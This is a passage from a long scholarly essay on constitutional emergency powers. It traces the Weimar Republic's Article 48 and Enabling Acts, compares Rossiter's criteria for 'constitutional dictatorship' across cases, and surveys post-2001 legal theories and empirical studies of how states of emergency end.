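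Schmitt regarded these powers as commissarial. Most German jurists thought the president could override only the seven listed rights. In an essay printed as an appendix to later editions of *Dictatorship*, Schmitt argued that the president could take any practical measure the danger required, so long as he made no permanent laws and left the presidency, the cabinet and the Reichstag in existence. The last limit still allowed a president to dissolve the Reichstag and call an election, because the Reichstag would continue to exist as an institution. By 1932 Schmitt also accepted that presidential decrees could serve as statutes, which removed most of the difference between a temporary measure and a law.

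### Decrees under Ebert and Hindenburg

Friedrich Ebert, a Social Democrat and the republic's first president, at first used Article 48 against armed revolts. Brandon Johnson (2020), in *Executives in Crisis*, describes how it worked in Saxony in October 1923, when Communists were preparing a rising. The government gave executive power to regional military commanders. When Saxony's prime minister refused to disband the workers' militias, troops marched in, and a federal commissioner set up military tribunals and censored sympathetic newspapers. The army gave up control once order returned, as a commissarial dictatorship requires.

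Article 48 worked against the Communists because the army disliked them. When right-wing rebels seized Berlin in March 1920, the government could not use it because the troops there sympathised with the rebels. That rising collapsed mainly because it was badly organised and the unions opposed it.

In 1923 the government also began to use Article 48 for economic policy. A dollar cost about 8,000 marks in December 1922 and a million the following August. The coalition parties could not agree on what to do, so Gustav Stresemann's cabinet issued about a dozen economic decrees. Johnson sees this as the important shift, since it turned a power for putting down revolts into a way of making law.

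Counts of Ebert's decrees are less secure than those for later years. An unsigned set of study notes, *Article 48*, gives 63 uses in 1923 and 1924. For the last years of the republic, under President Paul von Hindenburg, Johnson quotes figures from the historian Eberhard Kolb:

| Year | Emergency decrees | Laws passed | Days the Reichstag sat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 5 | 98 | 94 |
| 1931 | 44 | 34 | 42 |
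| 1932 | 66 | 5 | 13 |

If the figure for Ebert is roughly right, he issued decrees at about half the 1932 rate, so the collapse of ordinary lawmaking is more revealing than the number of decrees. By 1932 the Reichstag was passing about one law every ten weeks.

### How dissolution defeated the check

In March 1930 Hindenburg appointed Heinrich Brüning, who had no majority in the Reichstag, as chancellor. In July the Reichstag rejected Brüning's budget, so Hindenburg put it into force by decree. The Reichstag then voted to revoke the decree, which was the check the constitution provided. Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag the same day. Before the election, while there was no Reichstag to object, he issued a revised version of the same measures.

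The election that September raised the Nazis from 12 seats to 107. Afterwards the Social Democrats, though they disliked Brüning's policies, mostly refused to vote to revoke his decrees, because they feared another dissolution would help the Nazis again. The president could now get his way just by having the power to dissolve the Reichstag.

Hindenburg dissolved another Reichstag in September 1932. In the order, he gave as his reason the danger that the Reichstag would exercise its supervisory power by demanding the repeal of his latest emergency decree.

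The courts did not fill the gap, because they consistently refused to ask whether a measure was necessary. They did sometimes ask whether Article 48 permitted that kind of measure, and the supreme court ruled against one federal commissioner for appointing a state's representatives.

William Quirk, in his introduction to the 2002 edition of Rossiter's book, calls it a "fatal mistake" to let the president dissolve the body that was supposed to oversee him. He adds that the republic did not fail because of a drafting error, which is clearly right for 1932. After the July election, the Nazis and Communists held 319 of the 608 seats. Together they could bring down any government but would never form one. A Reichstag that nobody could dissolve might have revoked every decree without replacing them.

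The drafting did matter in 1930, when the two parties were still small and the Reichstag had just shown that it would use its power. The Czechoslovak constitution of the time, which Rossiter mentions, had a better design. It let a committee of twenty-four legislators issue emergency ordinances when parliament was not sitting, on the cabinet's recommendation and with the president's approval. Parliament and the courts could review the ordinances afterwards. Under such a rule, dissolving the Reichstag would not have left the president and his chancellor to govern alone.

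### The Enabling Act and its expiry date

An enabling act is a statute by which a legislature hands lawmaking power to the government. Germany passed two in 1923, and both expired as their sunset clauses required.

Stresemann asked for the first of the two enabling acts because his cabinet was uneasy about making economic law under Article 48 alone. The act let the cabinet override constitutional rights, but not cut pensions or unemployment insurance. It was to expire on 31 March 1924, or sooner if the parties in the government changed. The Social Democrats left the cabinet on 2 November, so the act lapsed after about three weeks in force. The next chancellor, Wilhelm Marx, obtained a stricter act that did not let him override constitutional rights. He also had to discuss each decree with two committees of fifteen, one from the Reichstag and one from the Reichsrat, the chamber that represented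 the states. This act expired on 15 February 1924.

Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. Four weeks later, after a fire in the Reichstag building, Hindenburg signed an Article 48 decree suspending all seven rights that the article allowed him to suspend. The police used it to arrest Communist deputies and some Social Democrats. On 23 March, with Nazi stormtroopers inside the chamber, the Reichstag passed a new Enabling Act by 444 votes to 94, with all the opposing votes coming from Social Democrats. All 81 Communists were absent, as were 26 of the Social Democrats, many of them in prison or in hiding.

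The act let the cabinet make laws without the Reichstag, including laws that departed from the constitution. But these laws could not affect the position of the Reichstag or the Reichsrat, and the president's powers were to stay as they were. The act would expire on 1 April 1937, or when another government replaced the one then in office.

The Reichstag extended the act in 1937 and again in 1939. In 1943 Hitler extended the Reichstag's own term and then prolonged the cabinet's lawmaking power by his own decree. The Allied occupation authorities repealed the act in September 1945.

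The Enabling Act's expiry date did not end the government's powers because the government could choose the people who would vote on renewing them. In July 1933 the cabinet used its new power to make the Nazi Party the only legal party, and from November voters could choose only a single list of Nazis and their approved guests. The act protected the Reichstag as an institution but did not regulate who could stand for election to it. When the Reichstag renewed the act in 1937, its members owed their seats to the government whose powers they were extending.

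The second expiry condition was also weaker than in 1923. Hitler had governed in coalition with the Nationalists, whose leader, Alfred Hugenberg, resigned in June 1933 as his party dissolved itself. Under Stresemann's wording, a change in the parties would have ended the act after three months. Hitler would hardly have given up power over a clause, but he would have had to break the law openly or ask for a new act, and the 1933 wording let him avoid both.

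The acts of 1923 show that an expiry date can hold when the next government needs the votes of a freely elected parliament. A date is little restraint if the holder of the power can first change the parliament, as happened under the Enabling Act. Arguably no date would have restrained Hitler, so his case is limited evidence about sunset clauses in general.

The act also fits poorly into Schmitt's two types. It let the cabinet make lasting laws that deviated from the constitution, which no commissarial dictator may do. But the Nazis never repealed the Weimar Constitution or wrote another. Like Sulla, Hitler received power legally from the old order and used it to build a new one.

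### Watkins and Friedrich

Frederick Watkins published *The Failure of Constitutional Emergency Powers under the German Republic* in 1939. He thought the decrees of 1923 had done a great deal of good, and he defended what he called constitutional dictatorship. In *Powers of the President During Crises*, Smith and Cotter (1960) report his three conditions for it: the dictatorship must be fairly short, it must always be legitimate, and the dictator must never have the final say on whether it is needed. It must aim to preserve the constitution, although it might take radical economic measures in the process.

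Watkins did not trust legislatures to supervise emergency rule, since a majority that the government controls will not restrain it. He preferred judges, though he regretted how slow they are. His argument about legislatures fits Britain better than Germany, where the Reichstag defied the government in July 1930 and was dissolved for it. The German courts did not provide the check he hoped for from judges, because they refused to consider whether emergency measures were necessary.

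Carl Friedrich, a German-born political scientist at Harvard, offered four criteria for emergency power in *Constitutional Government and Democracy*. The holder should be appointed by precise constitutional forms, should not decide whether there is an emergency, should have a strict time limit, and should use the power only to defend the constitution. He judged martial law, the French state of siege and constitutional emergency powers by these criteria and found modern practice inadequate. In Britain, for instance, a cabinet with a majority could impose martial rule more or less when it chose.

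Friedrich did not expect such rules to save a constitution that stops people from getting what they consider just. He compared them to a brake, which might bring a skidding constitutional order back under control while people made the necessary changes. He also thought that the army would ultimately decide the outcome. In Italy it stayed neutral, which was enough to let Mussolini take power, and in Germany it refused to march against Hitler. Soldiers therefore had to be positively attached to the constitution.

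### Rossiter's list

Rossiter compared Germany, France, Britain and the United States in *Constitutional Dictatorship* and ended with eleven criteria. Three concern entry:

1. Nobody should begin a constitutional dictatorship unless it is necessary, or even indispensable, to preserve the state and its constitutional order.
2. The people who will hold the power should not decide to begin it.
3. The government should make specific provision for its end before it begins.

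Four concern conduct:

4. Every use of emergency power, and every change in how the government is organised, should follow constitutional or legal requirements.
5. The holders should not invade any right or alter any procedure more than the crisis absolutely requires.
6. Their measures should not be permanent in character or effect.
7. The holders should represent every part of the public that wants to defend the constitution, which in practice means a coalition government.

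The last four concern exit, though the eighth applies throughout:

8. Somebody should remain ultimately responsible for every action.
9. The holders should not decide when to stop.
10. The dictatorship should not outlast the crisis.
11. Afterwards, political life should return as completely as possible to its earlier condition.

Friedrich's rule that the holder must not declare the emergency is the same as Rossiter's second criterion. Friedrich's demand for constitutional appointment is part of the fourth, and his demand that the power serve only to defend the constitution is close to the first. The two differ most on how the power ends, since Friedrich wants a strict time limit and Rossiter asks only for a specific provision, which could be an event or a vote. Because a firm date ends the power by itself, Friedrich doesn't need a rule like Rossiter's ninth.

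### Scoring four cases

The grades below are judgments, and several could be one step higher or lower. "On paper" means the rule formally existed but could not work in practice. Article 48 has two columns because its use changed so much.

| Criterion | Rome to 202 BC | Sulla | Article 48 to 1924 | Article 48, 1930–33 | Enabling Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Necessary | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No |
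| 2. Someone else begins it | Yes | On paper | No | No | On paper |
| 3. End provided for | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| 4. Lawful | Yes | On paper | Yes | Partly | On paper |
| 5. No more than needed | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| 6. Nothing permanent | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| 7. Broadly representative | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| 8. Somebody responsible | Partly | No | Yes | On paper | No |
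| 9. Someone else ends it | No | No | Yes | On paper | On paper |
| 10. Ends with the crisis | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| 11. Full return | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |

Rome does well, but it fails the ninth criterion outright because resigning was the dictator's own decision. It also fails the seventh because one man held the power. Rossiter repeats the old complaint that the patricians, the early aristocracy, more than once used the office to hold back the plebs.

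Article 48 met Rossiter's ninth criterion, which requires that someone other than the dictator decide when emergency power ends. The Roman dictatorship did not meet it, yet Article 48 ended far worse, so this requirement cannot be what kept Roman dictatorships short. Everybody in Rome could see when the Aequi had gone home, but nobody in Berlin could point to the day the depression ended. The Reichstag's right to end emergency measures was also of little use, because the president could dissolve the Reichstag for exercising it.

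The two columns for Article 48 grade the same text. The grades fall because Hindenburg replaced Ebert, the moderate parties could no longer form a majority, and the emergency was now an economic slump instead of a revolt. Most of what decides how an emergency clause works is outside its text.

The Enabling Act clearly meets only the third criterion, because it set an expiry date more definite than anything in the Roman sources. Sulla's dictatorship clearly meets none, yet he resigned. The criteria were never meant to predict whether a particular ruler will leave, and they don't. They are better at showing how much would hinder a ruler who wanted to stay.

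Rome's high marks are also weaker evidence than they look. Rossiter drew up his list after studying both the Roman dictatorship, his classic model, and the fall of Weimar, his chief warning, so it was likely to favour Rome over Weimar. A fairer test would use cases he had not studied.

### Rules without an enforcer

Most of the criteria describe what a good emergency government would do, but not who would make a bad one do it. The fifth forbids any step beyond what is absolutely necessary, but in Germany the president judged necessity and the courts deferred to him. The second and ninth come closest to assigning responsibility, though they specify only who must not decide.

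According to Smith and Cotter, Rossiter wanted the US Congress to have final responsibility for declaring that an emergency had begun or ended, and he put great faith in its investigating committees. He expected little from judges, and in a later book he called the Supreme Court impotent as an overseer of the war powers. Congress is at least a plausible enforcer, because the president cannot dissolve it. But it may be content to let the president carry on, and none of the criteria covers that case.

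Friedrich was more candid about the gap. As Smith and Cotter quote him, the only ultimate safeguard is "the people's own determination" to see emergency powers used for the constitution. He is probably right, but that means the criteria give the people a standard for judging and do not themselves protect them. A shared standard still has some value because it makes joint resistance easier.

The ninth criterion could also specify who enforces it. A constitution could allow a standing committee of the legislature, which the president cannot dismiss, to end the emergency by majority vote at any time. This would have helped in July 1930, but not in March 1933, when the police were arresting deputies, so Friedrich's question about the army's loyalty still applies.

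Smith and Cotter reject the whole approach. They argue that Watkins, Friedrich and Rossiter assumed without much evidence that a democracy must suspend constitutional government to survive. Britain and the United States had fought two world wars without doing so. Their legislatures had given the executive wide discretion by ordinary statute and kept it answerable. Smith and Cotter define constitutional government as lawful procedure and political responsibility, and say it does not have to be weak. In their view, calling wartime Britain a dictatorship only makes people more willing to accept a real one.

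They are right that the word "dictatorship" does harm, and that Rossiter stretched it to cover very different things. But they describe American practice too favorably. During the Second World War, the government interned about 70,000 American citizens of Japanese ancestry under an order that President Roosevelt signed. The government remained answerable to Congress and the voters, but neither stopped the internment. Orderly procedure gave little protection to a minority that the majority feared. Rossiter's fifth criterion gives grounds for condemning the internment, though it could not have prevented it.

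An early reviewer in The Spectator (1948) had a different complaint, that Rossiter wanted American emergency government to be both more constitutional and more dictatorial, and that these aims sat uncomfortably together. They are compatible in principle, since Rome gave its dictators enormous power but only for a narrow task and a short time. In practice, though, governments in every crisis like the advice that strengthens them, while the advice that limits them appeals mostly to their opponents.

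Rossiter's use of the Roman model presents a further difficulty. *Roman Roots for an Imperial Presidency* (Rudenstine, 2013) re-examines it. Accounts of the Roman dictatorship have changed since 1948, especially on the six-month limit. The American presidency is also a very different office. A Roman dictator took up a power he had not held before and gave up all of it when he resigned, whereas a president commands the army both before and after a crisis. The public therefore has no equivalent of a resignation to show that emergency rule is over.

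Quirk, writing shortly after the attacks of September 2001, adds that most of the criteria presuppose a crisis that ends. The third, tenth and eleventh refer to a return to normal, but officials were announcing that the war on terrorism would have no clear end. He still thought the government would need emergency powers, which means the list is least useful in the kind of crisis where those powers are likely to last longest.

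### Powers spread among agencies

All three writers imagined one identifiable holder of emergency power, a president or a cabinet. Levinson and Balkin argue that the United States has instead developed "distributed dictatorships", in which Congress has given many specialized agencies and officials power that nobody can review in time to matter. Their examples are the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, in the financial crisis that began in 2008, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, which can impose quarantines.

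By their definition, even a public health agency can exercise dictatorship, which means a right to make binding decisions and apply them "unhindered by timely legal checks". The agency's ban on evicting tenants during the COVID-19 pandemic took effect at once, but the Supreme Court did not stop it until August 2021, almost a year after the ban began.

Spreading power in this way has the advantage of limiting what any one agency can do. A central bank has no troops, and an official who may quarantine travellers cannot easily use that power to close the legislature. Each agency is also confined to a subject, much as a Roman dictator was confined to his *causa*. But a dictator could finish his task, whereas disease and financial panic will always be possible, and the agencies that deal with them are permanent.

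Rossiter's exit criteria are hard to apply to such a system, especially because Congress seldom repeals the powers it has granted. Nobody has seized power, and each grant may have been reasonable when Congress made it. But the arrangement would not end with one person's resignation or on a single date. Congress would have to repeal the statutes one at a time, in years when no crisis drew attention to them.

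## Theories of emergency power after 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States government arrested nearly a thousand foreigners and refused to publish their names. It held some American citizens in military prisons without charge, and Congress hurriedly passed the Patriot Act, which extended official surveillance. Legal scholars went back to Schmitt's claim that no law can govern an emergency. *Legal and Extralegal Emergencies* divides these scholars into legalists, who want the state to meet even a grave crisis by lawful means and to limit emergency power, and extralegalists, who think that a serious enough crisis calls for action outside the law.

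### Ackerman's rising majorities

*The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman 2004) contains the most detailed legalist design. Ackerman thought that terrorists might kill hundreds of thousands of people but could not take over a government, since they have no administration or police force to put in its place. He worried more about the panic after an attack, when politicians would pass a repressive law, and then a harsher one when the next attack showed that the first had not worked. Treating terrorism as a war would make this worse, because no surrender or treaty would ever end the war. But he thought a frightened public needs to see the government acting to prevent a second attack, so he would let the police briefly detain suspects without the usual evidence.

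Only an actual attack could start an emergency. Security services always have some threat to report, so a government that could act on secret warnings could declare an emergency whenever it liked. After an attack, the executive could act alone for one week, or for two if the legislature was not in session. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for two or three months. Extending it for another two months would require 60 percent of the vote, the two months after that 70 percent, and every later two-month period 80 percent. If a vote fell short, the emergency would lapse.

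Suppose terrorists attack on 1 March in a country whose legislature has 100 members, all of them present and voting. The executive acts alone until 8 March, and the first extension is for two months.

| Date of vote | Votes needed to continue | Members who can end it | Next vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March | 51 | 50 | 8 May |
| 8 May | 60 | 41 | 8 July |
| 8 July | 70 | 31 | 8 September |
| 8 September and after | 80 | 21 | Every two months |

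A governing party with 65 seats can carry the first two votes alone, which keeps the emergency going until 8 July. It then needs five votes from other parties, and from September it needs fifteen.

Ackerman expected the rising thresholds to change behavior well before September. A legislator who is afraid to look weak in March can vote for the emergency once or twice and then say it has lasted long enough. A president who will soon need the opposition's votes has a reason to use the powers mildly. The government also cannot let the emergency lapse and declare a new one with 51 votes, because the threshold comes down as slowly as it went up. If the vote on 8 September failed, a simple majority could not start another emergency until the following March.

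The same thresholds would tempt the government to hide its mistakes, so he proposed giving the opposition a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, with immediate access to all documents. The state would also compensate innocent people it had detained.

South Africa already had a simpler version, in which parliament can keep an emergency going for a little under four months by simple majority, and each later extension of up to three months needs 60 percent of all members. Ackerman admired the rule but saw that a dominant party could meet the threshold alone. The African National Congress won 266 of the 400 seats (66.5 percent) in the 1999 election, enough to renew an emergency indefinitely without other parties' votes. Poland allows only a single extension of sixty days. Ackerman thought this too rigid, because a country still in danger on the last day would have to break its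 own constitution to continue the emergency. Rousseau's ban on extensions has the same defect.

The South African rule counts all members of parliament, not only those voting, so a government cannot reach the threshold by arresting its opponents. Hitler's Enabling Act had the support of 83 percent of those voting but only about 69 percent of all Reichstag members, because many of its opponents were in prison or in hiding. A threshold of 80 percent would have stopped the act only if it counted every member.

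### What Tribe and Gudridge objected to

Tribe and Gudridge published the main reply, *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004), within months. They complained that Ackerman had said a great deal about votes but very little about powers. If a statute lists the emergency powers in advance, it may give the president some he doesn't need and leave out others he does. If Congress chooses them after an attack, it has to weigh liberty against security when it is least able to do so.

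They also doubted that repeated votes would bring out dissent. Members of a like-minded group often keep their doubts to themselves and drift towards a more extreme version of their existing beliefs, so support might grow with each vote. This is possible, but Ackerman had some evidence on his side. In the House of Representatives that passed the Patriot Act, 115 of the 435 members, or 26 percent, sided with the American Civil Liberties Union on at least four-fifths of the issues it tracked. He needed just over 20 percent, though those members might not all have held firm a few months after a massacre.

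The more damaging objection is that the effects of an attack spread beyond the declared emergency. Tribe and Gudridge cite a court that referred to 11 September when it upheld a public law library's refusal to admit a man without suitable identification. They also cite a prosecutor who told the jury in a gang member's assault trial that some terrorists are home-grown. No emergency clause covered either case. They feared that a sunset clause would make people less watchful, because the damage would seem contained. They also feared that each new attack would look like proof that the last emergency rules had been too weak, so the next set would protect rights less.

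They also thought Ackerman's scheme would grant powers at the wrong time, since surveillance that can prevent an attack is needed more before the attack than after it. They found the scheme "broad where it needs to be narrow". In their view, the most useful measures are routine and permanent, such as better translation and sharing of intelligence.

In his rejoinder, *This Is Not a War*, Ackerman argued that a framework adopted in a calm period would reduce the demand for new laws after an attack. That may be optimistic, because a government that cannot find 70 votes to renew an emergency can try to pass the same power as an ordinary law with 51, much as the French parliament made emergency measures permanent in 2017. A constitution could forbid this, but Ackerman thought amending the American constitution was hopeless and instead proposed a statute, which a later simple majority could repeal.

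### Statutes in place of a Roman office

In the same year, the political theorists John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino published *The Law of the Exception*, a typology of emergency powers. As Loevy explains in *An Introduction to the Theory of Crisis Containment*, they first separate systems with one set of rules for all times from systems with a second set for emergencies. They then divide the second group by where the emergency rules come from. In the Roman model, the constitution provides exceptional powers, as Article 48 did. In the legislative model, an ordinary legislature passes a statute that temporarily gives the executive special powers.

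In *Constitutional Design of Emergency Provisions*, Nazir (2014) calls the two types the executive model and the legislative model, and compares them on four features: who declares the emergency, who uses the powers, who decides when normal rules return, and who reviews what the government did. In the executive model, a president usually declares the emergency and uses the powers. In the legislative model, the legislature declares the emergency and the executive acts under its authority.

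Ferejohn and Pasquino observed that established democracies had largely stopped using their constitutional emergency powers since the Second World War and were relying on statutes instead. One reason is that a modern cabinet with a majority can get a law passed in days, whereas Rome needed a dictator partly because its ordinary magistrates could block each other. After bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham in November 1974, the British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism Act within eight days. The legislature can also set the limits of a statute, watch how the government uses it and amend it, and in many countries a court can review it. Governments probably also avoided their constitutional powers because people remembered what had followed from Article 48.

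An article from the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, quotes Ferejohn and Pasquino's own observation that unstable democracies use emergency powers far more than stable ones, often "to protect or prolong the incumbent government". A country with a secure parliament can safely leave emergencies to it, so the legislative model's good record is partly due to the stability of the countries that chose it, and the typology does not show that statutes made these democracies safe.

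Pakistan shows that a parliamentary vote may be a weak check on emergency power. According to Nazir, its president declares an emergency and parliament has three months to approve it, whereas in Britain, Australia and New Zealand an emergency lapses after seven days without approval. The Pakistani parliament may also extend its own term by up to a year during an emergency, so the legislators who are supposed to end it can keep their seats longer by letting it continue. The constitution bars the courts from questioning the declaration. Nazir traces this design to the Government of India Act of 1935, which the British wrote to control a colony.

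A weakness of the legislative model is that legislatures can easily keep emergency statutes in force. The British act of 1974 was to last six months, but Parliament renewed or replaced it for a quarter of a century and then passed a permanent law in 2000. In the United States, a 1976 statute was meant to control presidents' use of emergency powers. Johnson, in *Permanent Emergency*, finds that these controls have declined into routine renewal by the president, with little resistance from Congress or the courts. Emergency statutes are also less visible than a Roman dictator was, and few citizens could say which ones are in force today.

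### Breaking the law in the open

In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the US Supreme Court upheld the army's exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Justice Robert Jackson dissented, arguing that the court did more harm by calling the order constitutional than the army did by giving it, because the ruling established a principle that "lies about like a loaded weapon" for any later official to use.

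In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), the legal scholar Oren Gross argued that if judges and legislators stretch the law to cover a crisis, the stretched law will govern normal times too, and that if they refuse, officials will break the law quietly. He proposed that an official who believes disaster is near should break the law, say so openly, and submit to the public's judgment. The public can approve afterwards, for example through an act of the legislature, a pardon or a jury's acquittal, or it can let the courts punish him. Gross hoped that uncertainty about the outcome would keep the official from acting unless he had to. His proposal sets out a more definite procedure than Locke's for judging the use of prerogative.

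In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. The next year the minister, Franz Josef Jung, said he would give the order anyway if he had no other way to protect people on the ground. On Gross's view, it is better for a minister to break the law in such a case than for the law to permit the order, because the rule against killing innocent passengers stays intact and the minister has to answer for that particular decision.

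Loevy reports the two strongest criticisms, which both concern Gross's sharp line between lawful and unlawful action. The first is that officials are unlikely to admit breaking the law. The second is that there is no reason to think unlawful conduct spreads into normal government any less than lawful conduct does. History supports the first criticism. When American officials wanted to use brutal interrogation methods in 2002, they obtained a secret legal opinion that the methods were not torture, rather than announcing that they would break the law against it. Even Lincoln, who told Congress in 1861 that he trusted it to ratify what he had done, denied that his suspension of habeas corpus broke any law.

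Ackerman adds that once officials treat lawlessness as a virtue, they may stir up more fear and go on ruling without law. Mark Tushnet, another constitutional scholar, accepts Gross's view that so-called legal limits often disguise unlimited power, but he trusts legal judgments made afterwards no more than limits set in advance. According to Loevy, he relies instead on an active citizenry.

### Dyzenhaus on law in emergencies

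David Dyzenhaus, who had earlier criticised Schmitt, became Gross's main opponent. He holds that law can govern any emergency and that officials who act outside it give up their claim to act with authority. He accepts that some ordinary procedures may change, and Loevy describes him as willing to relax strict doctrines such as the separation of powers and to experiment with new institutions. One such experiment was a British tribunal in which lawyers with security clearance could challenge secret evidence on behalf of a suspect who was not allowed to see it.

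Zwitter (2012), in *The Rule of Law in Times of Crisis*, reaches a similar position from the work of Schmitt's rival Hans Kelsen, who held that every act of a state must rest on law. Zwitter separates an emergency from the event that caused it. A terrorist attack is over before the government can respond, so emergency powers can deal only with its effects, such as public disorder or ruined infrastructure. The powers should therefore end when the effects do, even if the threat of terrorism continues. Whether the effects have ended is also a clearer question for judges than whether the country is safe. Zwitter argues that a general threat never justifies an emergency, because it is neither urgent nor concrete.

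British judges had a chance to limit emergency power after 2001, when the government detained foreign terrorism suspects without trial. In December 2004 the country's highest court ruled that this breached the suspects' human rights, partly because British suspects who were just as dangerous remained free. Nearly all the judges still deferred to the government on whether there was an emergency. The ruling did not free anyone by itself, but within three months Parliament had replaced detention with orders that restricted suspects' movements.

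The case supports Dyzenhaus, though not completely. The judges had an effect, but the detainees had already spent up to three years in prison, and some then lived under severe restrictions. Dyzenhaus himself warned about "grey holes", where a prisoner has some legal rights but too few to protect him. He thought these worse than having no law at all, because they make arbitrary power look lawful. This is an important concession to Gross, because it means the defence of legality depends on judges who will ask hard questions, which the German courts of the 1920s and 1930s would not do.

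### Agamben, the ratchet and Lazar

In *State of Exception* (2003), the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben argued that governments had turned the suspension of law, once exceptional, into an ordinary way of governing. He traced this development from the French state of siege, through the First World War, when many parliaments handed lawmaking to cabinets, to President Bush's order of November 2001, which authorised the military to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely. Prisoners held under that order had neither the rights of criminal defendants nor those of prisoners of war. Loevy summarises Agamben's wider criticism as one of law itself, under which, in his account, some people remain subject to legal power but lose legal protection.

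Agamben also thought that Schmitt had chosen the wrong Roman model. A dictator was a magistrate with a task, whereas the *iustitium* was a suspension of the law that the Romans proclaimed in a crisis, and Agamben saw in it a space with no legal rules at all. If modern emergencies resemble the *iustitium* more than the dictatorship, there is no mandate to complete.

Agamben's claim that emergencies have become routine has good support. According to *Manufactured Emergencies* (2020), the United States has been in at least one state of emergency for forty years. But most of those emergencies let the president impose sanctions on foreign governments and individuals, and American courts and elections continued throughout. Agamben's theory gives little help in distinguishing a sanctions order from a prison camp, which is what anyone trying to limit emergency power most needs to do.

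In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), the American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule questioned the belief, held by many civil libertarians, that emergency powers work like a ratchet. A ratchet turns in only one direction, and on this view each crisis leaves the government stronger than before. Posner and Vermeule asked what would prevent a reversal, since voters and legislators who can grant a power can also withdraw it, and groups that favour liberty can organise as well as those that favour security. Americans could also criticise the government far more freely in 2001 than in 1918, when courts were sending opponents of the First World War to prison. If every war had tightened the ratchet, they should have had hardly any liberty left by 2001. A measure that survives a crisis may do so because it proved useful.

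The treatment of Japanese Americans partly supports their view. The camps closed, President Ford symbolically rescinded the original order in 1976, and in 1988 Congress gave each surviving internee $20,000. Ackerman accepts that this was a real recovery but says it was slow, and he doubts that a country will have decades to recover between terrorist attacks. The Supreme Court did not disown *Korematsu* until 2018.

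Posner and Vermeule seem right that rights do not simply shrink with each crisis. Their argument is weaker for executive power, which can remain expanded after rights recover. Americans regained their freedom of speech after each war, but presidents kept many of the powers Congress had given them by statute. Posner and Vermeule's evidence also comes mostly from the United States, where democracy survived every emergency, whereas in Germany a single expansion of emergency power that was not reversed in time was enough to end democracy.

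Nomi Claire Lazar rejects the sharp line between norm and exception that Schmitt, Agamben and Gross all draw. In *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* (2009), she argues that people always value both order and rights, and that an emergency changes how much weight each should get without bringing in a different morality. Governments limit rights in normal times too, for instance when they quarantine a sick traveller. Officials also remain constrained in an emergency, much as Roman dictators were, including by informal checks such as their colleagues' opinions and the prospect of having to explain themselves later.

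Her view makes emergency rule less mysterious and removes the excuse that normal moral judgment does not apply. It also fits Tribe and Gudridge's observation that emergency habits spread into ordinary life. But if an emergency differs from normal life only by degrees, nobody can identify the day it ends, and a ruler can give up his powers so gradually that he never fully gives them up. She can reply that a legislature may still set an end date, much as it sets a voting age without believing that people change overnight on their birthdays. The facts do not determine that date, however, so it matters a good deal who can change it.

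### Whether rules bind the people with the soldiers

In Tribe and Gudridge's account of Ackerman's proposal, if a president ignored a failed vote, the courts would immediately start to hear detainees' petitions for release, and the president could no longer pretend that he was only fighting "a bunch of minority politicians". This would not physically stop him, but every general, official and police officer would know from the same day that the president's orders had become unlawful. A count of 79 votes to 21 is useful here because nobody can argue about what it means.

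In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), Posner and Vermeule argued that law hardly constrains a modern president in a crisis, and that the real constraints are elections and public opinion. *The Bound Executive* (2021) challenges this kind of claim with evidence from countries' responses to the pandemic in 2020. The pandemic is a fairly easy test for legal constraints, however, because few governments had any reason to send troops against a court that ruled on a lockdown.

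The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A president who depends on other people's obedience has to care whether they think he is acting lawfully, and a clear rule helps them agree on whether he is. The rule adds much less if he commands a force that will obey him anyway, as Sulla did, whose soldiers would not have disbanded because 21 senators had voted against him.

### Lawful and unlawful precedents

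Gross and Machiavelli both feared the precedents that emergencies set. Machiavelli wanted lawful emergency powers so that no leader would set an example of lawbreaking, while Gross thinks later leaders will misuse the lawful powers themselves. Real cases support both fears, but nobody has measured which kind of harm lasts longer.

How long the emergency action lasts may matter more. Gross's proposal suits a single act, such as shooting down an airliner, because the act is over by the time the public judges it. It suits months of detention or rule by decree much less well, because the official still holds the power while people are deciding whether to forgive him. That power also has no expiry date, since no law gave it to him.

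## How often modern emergencies end

Ackerman, Gross and their critics argued mostly from a few famous cases. Between 2015 and 2023 Bjørnskov and Voigt studied hundreds of less famous ones, and their results are less alarming. Most governments that declared a state of emergency seem to have kept to their constitutions, and people in many countries soon had the same rights as before. But much emergency power has legally lasted past its term.

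### Who breaks the rules

At least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014. *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) separates the emergencies that followed natural disasters from those that followed political turmoil, such as a coup or an insurrection. Where the constitution makes it easy to declare an emergency, governments declare more of them after disasters, but not after turmoil. A president who fears a coup will probably declare an emergency even if the procedure is difficult.

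Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, examined 853 declarations and classed 115 of them, about 13 percent, as unlawful. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their book on emergencies, give the test. An emergency is unlawful if any of these is true:

- the government did not follow the constitution's rules when it declared the emergency;
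- the government went beyond the constitution's emergency provisions while the emergency lasted;
- the emergency continued past the longest term the constitution allows.

Since the 115 cases cover all three kinds of breach, at most 13 percent of the emergencies overstayed. This figure offers limited reassurance, because an emergency can overstay in this sense only if the constitution sets a maximum term, and many don't. An emergency that parliament keeps renewing on time may never overstay. Even Hitler's Enabling Act was renewed before it was due to expire in 1937.

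Autocratic governments broke the rules more often than democratic ones, and emergencies after political turmoil were unlawful more often than those after natural disasters. In a separate analysis of 97 emergencies that governments declared in response to domestic events, Bjørnskov and colleagues also found that breaches were more likely during a recession, in countries whose constitutions allow an emergency on many grounds, and in countries whose parliaments have two chambers.

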